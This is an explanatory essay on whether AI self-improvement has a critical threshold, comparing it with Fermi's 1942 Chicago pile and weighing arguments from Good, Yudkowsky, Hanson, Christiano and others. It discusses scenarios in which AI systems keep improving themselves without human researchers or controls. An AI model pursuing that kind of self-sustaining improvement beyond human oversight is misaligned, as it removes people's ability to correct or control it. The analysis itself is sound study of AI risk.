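# Is there a critical threshold of intelligence for a self-sustaining AI intelligence explosion?

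## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea of a critical mass came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do the same work better or faster, and AI progress therefore keeps accelerating. Part of this loop already exists, since engineers at AI companies use AI models to write and debug software, including the software that trains the next models. But people still choose the research directions and pay for the computers. The question is whether there is a point past which the process would continue without them.

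Many writers compare such a point to the critical size of a nuclear pile, the early name for a reactor. Workers add uranium to the pile, and once it passes the critical size, it sustains a chain reaction by itself. People developed the comparison for AI in stages, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### Turing's minds and Good's machine

The mathematician Alan Turing compared ideas entering a machine to neutrons entering an atomic pile. He made the comparison in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking (Turing, 1950), while answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing. The objection was that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, in a pile below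 critical size, a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion were "supercritical", meaning that a single idea may lead them to a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He considered animal minds definitely subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

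Turing's threshold is the point at which each idea that enters a mind produces one new idea, like the point in an atomic pile at which each neutron produces one more. But nothing in this analogy improves the mind that has the ideas. Later in the same section, Turing discusses how to make better machines, but there a human experimenter makes the improvements by teaching one "child machine", seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. He described the analogy and the paragraph after it as "recitations tending to produce belief" and said that neither claimed to be a convincing argument.

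In a famous passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

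Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The machine must surpass every person at every intellectual activity, including poetry and law, but his reasoning depends only on machine design. A system that was superb at AI research and hopeless at everything else could start the same loop. The definition also compares the machine with individuals, while AI research is done by many people at once.

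Good's passage does not justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better still, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. An explosion requires improvements large enough to keep further improvements coming, and Good gives no reason to think they would be.

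### The pile as a picture of self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connected Good's loop to the nuclear pile. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that an AI's intelligence might leap upwards once the AI passed a critical point, and he drew two lessons from the first pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The first was that the pace of AI research may be a poor guide to the pace of a self-improving AI, since physicists took years to build the pile, but once it ran, the reaction proceeded on the timescale of nuclear interactions. The second was that small differences can matter a great deal. Self-improvement dies out if each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, but grows if each triggers 1.0006. Just as the physicists started a chain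 reaction by adding material slowly and steadily, steady work by human programmers could produce a sudden change in what an AI does.

Later that year Yudkowsky debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts, later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving tools.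 Hanson argued that this was because most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. If UberTool is implausible, he asked, why is a small team of self-improving AIs any more plausible? Yudkowsky replied in the comments that part of the difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into its input.

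He used the pile to illustrate that kind of loop. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, distinguished a cascade, where one thing leads to a different thing (farming leads to trade, trade to debt records, debt records to writing), from a cycle, where a process's output repeatedly feeds back into it. A chain reaction is a very regular cycle. He conceded that self-improving AI would be less regular, because nobody can make the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. He suggested looking at the process as a whole and asking what an AI's average multiplication factor is, meaning how many further improvements each improvement leads to.

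By 2013 he was treating the pile more cautiously. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Good's paragraph (without the proviso about docility), introduces the pile, and then says in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intends no argument by analogy. He uses the pile as a simple example before turning to a more complicated process. He wants to know the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability an AI gets when it uses its thinking to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had named the corresponding assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

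Yudkowsky describes how the future might look if that return were low, middling or high. In the low case, a "fizzle", an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might get back only the logarithm of w, because many problems in computer science require exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the next return to only about 6.915, and later returns hardly increase. In the middling case, "combustion", AI joins an economy that already grows roughly exponentially, no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total, and growth speeds up gradually. In the high case, the "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and can put the gains back to work quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. He presents these as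 positions people have taken, and each involves many assumptions besides the size of the return.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) gives the plainest statement of the analogy. When people add fissile material to a pile, little happens until the pile reaches a critical mass, after which the reaction runs much faster than the human actions that assembled it. Similarly, as people add intelligence to "a pile of intelligence", perhaps little happens until a critical level, beyond which a chain reaction of improvements moves faster than the people who started it. Grace wanted to stop people from confusing this analogy with the leap in explosive power in the 1940s. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. That leap came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with no alternatives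 in between, and she sees no obvious counterpart to that in AI.

Grace qualifies the claim with "perhaps", and it also depends on what "intelligence" means. Someone could increase intelligence by making one system cleverer, running more copies of it, or giving it more computers, and these may not have the same effect.

The nuclear comparison is still in use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the dangers of AI in 2025, and its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, includes a page called *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. The page retells the Chicago story to argue that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the process in advance. It also says that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. This is meant as a reason for caution about the danger, but it is equally a reason for caution about anyone's claim to know where the threshold is.

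### What goes into AI research

To say what might multiply in an AI's case, we need to know what AI researchers do. They think of an idea, such as a new way to arrange the calculations inside a model or a better way to select training data, and write code to try it. They then run experiments, usually on models much smaller than the ones they hope to sell, and compare the results. Most ideas fail or help only a little. The successful ones go into a large training run, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well on its training data. The researchers then test the model, and what they learn suggests new ideas.

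Developing ideas and writing code take labour, which people or AI systems can supply. Experiments and training runs also take compute, a term researchers use both for computation, measured in arithmetic operations, and for the specialised chips that perform it. A lab with few chips has to wait for results, however good its researchers are.

Much of the progress is in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation is needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The lab can then use less computation, or use the same chips as before to train a better model. If a method halves the computation needed to run a model, the lab can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. If those copies do AI research, this creates a feedback loop in which better software provides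 more research labour to improve the software further.

### Kinds of growth

Growth that gets "faster and faster" can follow quite different curves. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the $500, so his income stays the same. If he reinvested the money at the same 5 per cent, his capital would grow exponentially, that is, at a rate proportional to its current size. It would double about every 14 years for as long as the interest rate held.

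If the interest rate also rises with the capital (5 per cent on $10,000, 10 per cent on $20,000, and so on) and interest is added continuously, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum becomes infinite after 20 years. With y for the quantity and m for a constant, dy/dt = my gives exponential growth and dy/dt = my² gives growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Any power of y above 1 has the same result.

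Growth can also fall between these cases, with doubling times that shrink forever but not fast enough for the curve to reach infinity at any date. The table gives an invented example of each case, all starting from a doubling time of 12 months.

| Kind of growth | First five doubling times (months) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | 1,200 months |
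| Faster than exponential, but finite at every date | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | about 35 months | about 62 months |
| Infinite in finite time | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |

Some authors reserve "intelligence explosion" for the bottom row. The broader sense used here also includes the middle row, but not the top row, where a constant doubling time means that progress isn't accelerating. The reaction in a pile held slightly past its critical point grows exponentially, so it wouldn't count as an explosion in this sense. It would also be hard to distinguish the lower two rows after seeing only the first three doublings.

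No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that predicts infinity on a certain date stops being true before that date, when the process runs short of chips, electricity or undiscovered ideas. The process could still be large and harmful. As a character in a dialogue on the If Anyone Builds It page objects, a limit isn't low just because it exists. A process that stopped after ten doublings would have grown about a thousandfold, which is enough to change a great deal.

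### Automation, acceleration and self-sustaining acceleration

Popular accounts tend to treat several claims about AI as one. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) introduces "intelligence explosion" as one of a few names for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence, and warns that AI systems are approaching a "critical threshold". But an explosion is a kind of growth, which is different from surpassing human ability. It helps to ask separately whether AI can do all of AI research, whether AI progress accelerates, and whether the acceleration sustains itself.

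Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. If a lab handed all its research to AI systems that work ten times as fast as its staff did, progress would speed up tenfold once. It would speed up again only if the improvements those systems found outweighed the growing difficulty of finding the next ones. Otherwise, the lab would get a burst of progress that slowly faded. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* treats automation and its effects separately. It assumes that a capable digital worker arrives, setting aside whether and when that will happen, and examines what feedback loops would follow.

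AI progress can accelerate while people still do much of the work. For example, AI assistants might save researchers a tenth of their time this year and a third next year. Progress can accelerate even without help from AI, if investors keep paying for more researchers and chips at an increasing rate. A graph of AI progress that bends upwards is therefore weak evidence of a chain reaction until someone subtracts the effect of the extra spending.

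Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. When better AI software alone drives the acceleration, with hardware and human labour held fixed, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. A lab could test for one by freezing its headcount, buying no more chips, and checking whether each doubling of algorithmic efficiency still arrives sooner than the last, though no lab is likely to do this.

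## How the first nuclear pile reached criticality

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team tested directly whether a pile of uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. They drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time and watched whether the neutron count levelled off or kept climbing. They could predict the result because they had measured about thirty smaller piles, and then this one as they built it.

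### The pile under Stagg Field

The pile stood in a rackets court beneath the stands of the University of Chicago's Stagg Field. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which needed much larger reactors to make plutonium. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the pile as a lattice of uranium lumps embedded in graphite. Fermi wrote the report soon after the experiment, and it stayed secret until 1951.

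In an appendix, his colleagues reported using about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. They pressed or cast the uranium and oxide into 19,480 lumps. They stacked graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick, and every other layer held uranium. Pure uranium metal was scarce, so they put the six tons they had near the centre and used oxide elsewhere.

### What k measures

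When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape from the pile, or be absorbed by the graphite, an impurity or the uranium itself without causing fission.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a training handbook, defines it as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. Suppose 1,000 neutrons start a generation, 400 of them cause fissions, and each fission releases an average of 2.4 neutrons. The next generation has 960 neutrons, so k is 0.96. If the builders can get 20 more of the 1,000 neutrons to cause fissions, the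 next generation has 1,008 neutrons and k is 1.008.

A pile is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is exactly 1, and supercritical when k is above 1. In the example, losing slightly fewer neutrons moves the pile from subcritical to supercritical. This is why the builders were so careful about size, arrangement and purity.

Size matters because fission produces neutrons throughout the pile, but they escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight and its surface area by four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. An infinite lattice would lose none this way, so its k is the highest a given design can reach. If that k is below 1, no pile of that design can sustain a chain reaction, however large it is.

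Arrangement matters because fission releases fast neutrons, while slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, the rare isotope that accounts for most fissions in natural uranium. Graphite slows neutrons through repeated collisions and absorbs few of them. But uranium-238, the common isotope, captures many neutrons at intermediate speeds. Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard therefore proposed gathering the uranium into lumps, so that many neutrons would slow down in the graphite before reaching uranium again.

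Impurities could lower k by absorbing neutrons. An early test lattice at Columbia University in 1941 had a k of 0.87, and the iron cans that held its uranium oxide absorbed neutrons. The next one, without the cans, reached 0.918. By 1942 the Chicago group was testing each design in a column about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high. They put a neutron source near the bottom and used indium foils, which neutrons make radioactive, to measure how quickly the number of neutrons fell towards the top. The number falls more slowly in a lattice that better replaces lost neutrons, so the group used the rate to calculate what k would be in an infinitely large lattice.

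The reproduction factor for an infinitely large pile came to 1.032 for uranium oxide in one brand of graphite, 1.039 for the oxide in a purer brand, and about 1.07 for uranium metal. All three were above 1, so the group knew before construction began that a large enough pile would work, though not exactly how large it had to be.

### A pile below criticality

Groh (2004) explains in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals* that fission continues in a subcritical pile, even though a k below 1 prevents a self-sustaining chain reaction. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously all the time, and each neutron they release starts a chain that eventually dies out.

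If this source supplies S neutrons in every generation, the pile also contains kS neutrons descended from the previous generation's supply, k²S from the one before that, and so on. The total levels off at S + kS + k²S + ... = S/(1−k), which is 1/(1−k) times what the source supplies per generation.

| k | Steady neutron level, as a multiple of the source | Generations for a single burst of neutrons to fall by half |
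|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) gives the same calculation for a source of 1,000 neutrons a second. The neutron level is 2,500 a second when the multiplication factor k is 0.6 and 71,400 a second when k is 0.986.

Most of the rise comes as k gets very close to 1. Raising k from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the neutron level by ten. The count can therefore rise sharply while the pile is still subcritical and entirely dependent on its neutron source. For AI, the closest equivalent to that source is the work of human researchers. Fermi also noticed that with k just below 1, the count took a long time to reach its steady level, which makes it harder to tell a slow approach to a plateau from growth that won't stop.

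### Predicting the critical layer

Fermi therefore plotted a quantity that fell as the count rose. As the pile grew, his group left an indium foil near its centre every night and measured the foil's radioactivity in the morning. The uranium emitted enough neutrons on its own, so they added no other source.

If an infinite lattice had a k of exactly 1, the foil's activity, A, would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A would stay constant. In a lattice with a higher k, A grows faster than that, so R²/A falls. At the critical size, stray neutrons alone would drive A to infinity, and R²/A would be zero. Fermi could therefore plot R²/A against the number of layers and estimate where the curve would reach zero.

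The table gives some of his measurements. The last column uses a cruder version of his method and gives the layer at which a straight line through that row's value of R²/A and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers laid | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | Effective radius, R (cm) | R²/A | Critical layer by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 47.5 |
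| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The crude straight-line method gets within nine layers of that when the pile is less than half built. It errs on the safe side because the curve flattens as it falls, so a straight line reaches zero too soon. The activity column is much less helpful. Activity more than triples between layers 45 and 51 and nearly triples again by layer 54, but these figures alone don't show where it will grow without limit. Reactor operators still use the same method, and the U.S. Department of Energy handbook teaches them to estimate the critical point from a plot of the inverse of the multiplied count.

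The prediction depended on a theory of which quantity would reach zero at criticality, and on a single measurement, the neutron count, that responded directly to k. It also depended on each layer changing k only slightly, so that the group could measure, lay a few more bricks and measure again. If one layer had taken the pile from far below criticality to far above it, the curve would have been no use.

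Theory and the small test columns weren't enough by themselves to predict the pile's critical size accurately. The group had planned a sphere of about 75 layers and enclosed the pile in a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if k fell short. They needed neither the full sphere nor the pump. After the pile was running, Fermi concluded that the columns had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. Because the leakage from a pile changes slowly with its size, even a small error in k can change the required size by many layers of graphite.

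As the pile neared the critical layer, the group kept strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, in slots in the pile and removed them once a day to measure how close it was to criticality. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile subcritical. The group stopped building at the 57th layer on the evening of 1 December, about one layer past the critical size, and locked the cadmium in place until Fermi could be there.

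### 2 December

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a booklet based on participants' accounts, describes the day almost minute by minute. The physicists crowded onto a balcony above the court. One man stood ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three others stood above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it. George Weil, a physicist on the floor below, operated the last control rod.

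At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull the rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The counters clicked faster, and a pen recording the neutron level began to climb. Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it leveled off there. Each time Weil moved the rod, k came a little closer to 1 and the count rose to a new plateau. At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

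They tried again in the afternoon. At 3:25 Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project at Chicago, that this time the trace would not level off. Over the next few minutes he calculated the rate of rise several times on a slide rule. In a subcritical pile the neutron intensity rises more and more slowly until it levels off, but here it kept rising by the same proportion each minute. Fermi announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. The group shut the pile down at 3:53, at a power of about half a watt.

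### Why the pile grew slowly enough to control

Fermi estimated that k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, because 1.0006 to the power of 1,155 is about 2. The time this takes depends on the generation time, which is the average interval between one generation of neutrons and the next (or, in AI, between one system and its successor).

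Nearly all neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge at the moment of fission. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. If all neutrons were prompt, a k of 1.0006 would double the reaction rate about every 1.2 seconds. The rate would grow more than a quadrillionfold within a minute, and nobody could have controlled it by hand.

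But a small fraction of neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, are delayed. They are released when some fragments of the split nucleus decay, milliseconds to minutes later. With k at 1.0006, each neutron leads to only about 0.994 prompt neutrons in the next generation, so the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons, and it can grow only as fast as they arrive.

Accounts differ on how fast the reaction grew. If Anyone Builds It gives a doubling time of two minutes for the radioactivity, which would make a generation last about a tenth of a second. Fermi's report gives a doubling time of roughly one minute with the cadmium fully out, and a relaxation time of about two minutes. The relaxation time is how long the reaction takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so two minutes corresponds to a doubling time of 83 seconds. Fermi's figures therefore imply a generation of about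 0.05 to 0.07 seconds. The accounts may differ because someone mistook his relaxation time for a doubling time, or because the last rod was still partly in on 2 December and k was below 1.0006. On any of these figures, the delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation by a factor of 50 or more.

The total growth that afternoon is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The website's factor of 16,000 assumes 14 doublings in 28 minutes. If each doubling took 83 seconds, 28 minutes would allow about 20 doublings, a factor of more than a million. But a footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy booklet gives 3:36 as the now accepted official start time, which would leave 17 minutes, enough for about 12 doublings.

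The pile was easy to control. With one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. To hold the pile at a chosen level, an operator pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the count to rise, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. The operator then moved it a centimetre or two occasionally to make up for changes in air pressure. The group had also built an automatic regulator but hardly used it.

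At a k of about 1.0065, the pile would have reached prompt criticality, where the prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction and growth no longer has to wait for the delayed ones. The pile stayed below that point because the group decided to stop building at the 57th layer, which they could do because they knew at which layer it would become critical. Fermi reported that k was 1.0006 with every strip of cadmium already out, so there was nothing left to pull. *If Anyone Builds It* instead credits Fermi with not ordering the rod out any further.

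The physicists' knowledge was most certain at very low power. On 12 December they ran the pile at about 200 watts and no higher, because it had no shielding and there was a public street outside. Reactors that produce useful power have complications that a half-watt pile avoids, and nuclear physicists have made wrong predictions about conditions they hadn't tested. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about three times its expected force because its designers had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel would be inert.

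## Which parts of the comparison with a nuclear pile hold for AI

Fermi could predict when the pile would become critical because he knew what was multiplying, what was holding it back, and how much each layer changed the balance. People who compare AI to the pile assume that similar facts hold for AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Improvements to AI systems lead to further improvements.
2. A single number, the average yield, sums up how many further improvements each one leads to.
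3. The yield rises as AI systems become more capable.
4. A small rise in the yield, from just below 1 to just above it, turns a process that dies out into one that runs away.

If all four are true, ordinary human work that makes AI slightly more capable could at some point set off a chain reaction.

### Improvements that lead to improvements

Improvements to AI almost certainly lead to further improvements, since a lab that speeds up its experiments can run more of them. The same is true of many other tools. In his opening post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson describes how tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. When the circles are short and the tools help each other a lot, all the tools improve quickly, in what he calls a storm of mutual improvement. He adds that such storms usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed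 the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky responds to this kind of evidence in his 2013 paper. He argues that farming, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, whereas an AI could make such improvements to itself. He is right that the historical feedback loops lacked this step, but that also means we can't use them to estimate how large the gains would be with it.

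An improvement also lasts, whereas a neutron is used up when it splits a nucleus and has to be replaced by new ones. If an engineer makes a training program 10 per cent faster, it stays 10 per cent faster and helps with every later project, so there is no obvious point at which to stop counting the further improvements it leads to. If the improvements stop coming, the AI system keeps its gains, but the neutron count in a subcritical pile falls back to the level its neutron source can maintain.

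AI has no close counterpart to the neutrons that leak out of a pile. AI progress can slow because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. This difficulty probably grows as research advances, whereas leakage becomes less of a problem as a pile grows.

### Summing up the yield in one number

Counting neutrons makes sense because they are all alike. Improvements to AI range from a small bug fix to the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern chatbots, so we learn very little by counting them as equals.

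In a written exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether it was possible to measure how fast the research community improves its systems (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky said it obviously wasn't, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested tracking the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

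Christiano's measure solves the counting problem because it puts the bug fix and the transformer on the same scale. But it may not measure what matters for the loop, since a model that summarises documents for a tenth of the cost isn't necessarily better at choosing experiments. The yield is useful as a single number only if efficiency gains turn into research gains at a fairly steady rate.

If they do, the arithmetic of a subcritical pile applies to AI, with human researchers as the neutron source. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements. Then each improvement that people make by themselves results in 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 improvements, counting itself. AI would be responsible for nine-tenths of all improvements, but if the people stopped working, the improvements would soon stop too. An AI system could therefore do most AI research without being close to sustaining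 it alone.

### Whether fire is a better comparison

In a pile, the number of neutrons in flight grows, while the amount and arrangement of the uranium determine k. At low power, adding neutrons doesn't change k. Similarly, in Turing's version of the analogy, ideas multiplied, while the mind determined how many ideas each one led to. But in simple models of self-improving AI, a single quantity, intelligence, both grows and determines how fast it grows.

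A commenter on the 2021 exchange objected to the nuclear comparison for this reason and suggested fire instead. Heat makes fuel burn, which produces more heat, and the reaction keeps going only if there is enough heat.

Suppose a fire's heat each minute is the square of its heat the minute before, divided by 10. If the heat starts at 9, it falls to 8.1, 6.6, 4.3 and 1.9, and the fire dies. If it starts at 11, it rises to 12.1, 14.6, 21.4 and 46, and keeps growing. The threshold is a heat of 10. But in a pile with a k of 0.9, the reaction dies out whether it starts with nine neutrons or a million.

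This affects how an intelligence explosion could begin. If AI is like a pile, the effects of a temporary burst of effort would fade, because the burst would not change the yield. If AI is like a fire, a lab could put all its staff and chips into AI research for a year, push its systems past the threshold, and then let them continue alone. Yudkowsky lists a similar possible beginning, in which someone with money runs existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

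The commenter is right about the simple models, but a real lab's progress depends on how capable its models are, how many copies it can run, how many chips it has for experiments, and how many good ideas remain. If the supply of chips is fixed while the software improves, that supply affects the threshold, a little as the dryness of wood affects how much heat a fire needs. AI systems also don't cool down as fires do, so a burst of research that failed to start a chain reaction would still leave better systems behind, although it would also have used up some of the easier ideas.

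### The argument from chimpanzees

The analogy works only if yield rises with capability. Even then, AI systems could keep getting more capable without their yield ever reaching 1, just as some pile designs stay subcritical at any size.

The main evidence that AI would cross a critical threshold, as a nuclear pile does, is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, starts with how similar the two species' brains are. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" module. The human brain has some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. So gradual changes in a brain can cross a threshold, and the same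 could be true of AI.

In 2013, Yudkowsky put less weight on brain size and thought most of the difference between early hominids and humans was in the algorithms. He argued that if making an early hominid's brain four times larger were enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly. The distinction matters for AI because a lab can make a model larger whenever it can afford the chips, but it may have to wait years for a better algorithm.

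He did, however, infer from the brain's growth that better algorithms had made a larger brain more worthwhile. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a species in rough evolutionary balance should gain about as much from spending a little more energy on its brain as on its immune system. If better algorithms had made extra brain tissue less useful, the brain would have shrunk, but it grew. In this case, one kind of improvement increased the return on another.

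Yudkowsky also argued that later steps in human evolution didn't take ever longer. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He reasoned that if steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, a mind that improved itself would make accelerating gains, because each gain would increase the pressure. He expected a mind too weak to make significant improvements to stop improving and a stronger one to improve faster and faster, with only a narrow range between them, and he called this "bottleneck or breakthrough". But he also thought that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over hominid history. If so, steady gains would have needed increasing pressure, and the fossil record would be weaker evidence for his view.

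### Evolution wasn't trying to build scientists

Christiano gives the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, where he writes that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and a change that is smooth by that measure can be abrupt by another, such as the ability to do science. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly and developers to find general reasoning early, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

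Yudkowsky accepted that general reasoning might well arrive early, but said progress wouldn't necessarily be slow afterwards, because a lab could immediately give the new system a hundred times more computing power. He also argued that some small changes to a mind must add many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, because natural selection produced humans from something like a chimpanzee by adding a few genes at a time.

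In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's reply but called the arguments on both sides quite speculative, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A response to his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, makes the disagreement easier to settle. The commenter wrote that since humans evolved, there must have been simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture. The disagreement depends on whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent changes. If they look for them constantly, they'll probably find each one soon after it becomes possible, and the gains will arrive in smaller steps. If everyone overlooks a change for years while models and chips improve, the gain will be large when someone makes it.

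Pope rejects the inference from evolution altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He is replying to a related argument that evolution built human minds that then improved much faster than evolution could improve them, and that AI training will produce something similar.

### How much of the difference is culture

Another reply is that people got to the moon by building on the mathematics, metalworking and writing they inherited from earlier generations, not by being individually clever. People can pass on their discoveries, whereas a chimpanzee's mostly die with it. Yudkowsky recognised the difficulty, and asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from individual intelligence and how much from a single gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge.

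If the second part is large, AI can't repeat it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the beginning of conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so they start with much of what people have accumulated. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language and science may have been thresholds for humans, but that neither is guaranteed to be one for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

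In the comment thread *How is this not a surface analogy?*, Hanson says the gap between humans and chimpanzees became so wide partly because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Once the ancestors of humans had better brains, chimpanzees had no way to get the genes for them, so the improvement could spread only as humans spread. AI companies, by contrast, can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

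But appealing to culture doesn't remove the threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. Culture behaves rather like a chain reaction. Knowledge stays at a low level if each generation forgets more than it discovers, but it accumulates for as long as each generation passes on even slightly more than it received. A modest improvement in how well people learn from each other could be enough to start that accumulation.

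The chimpanzee comparison shows that modest changes in brains can have enormous effects on what a population achieves. It is much weaker evidence about the yield of AI research, because early humans did not use their better brains to design even better ones.

### Ideas that get harder to find

One of the philosopher David Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easier ones, a lab needs more research effort for each further gain, so the yield could fall even while its AI systems become more capable.

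Yudkowsky notes that each time a chess program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, it looks ahead only a fixed number of extra moves, and its rating rises by a roughly equal amount. But he adds that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. A researcher who looked only at hardware would conclude that chess programs face steep diminishing returns, and would miss the larger source of progress.

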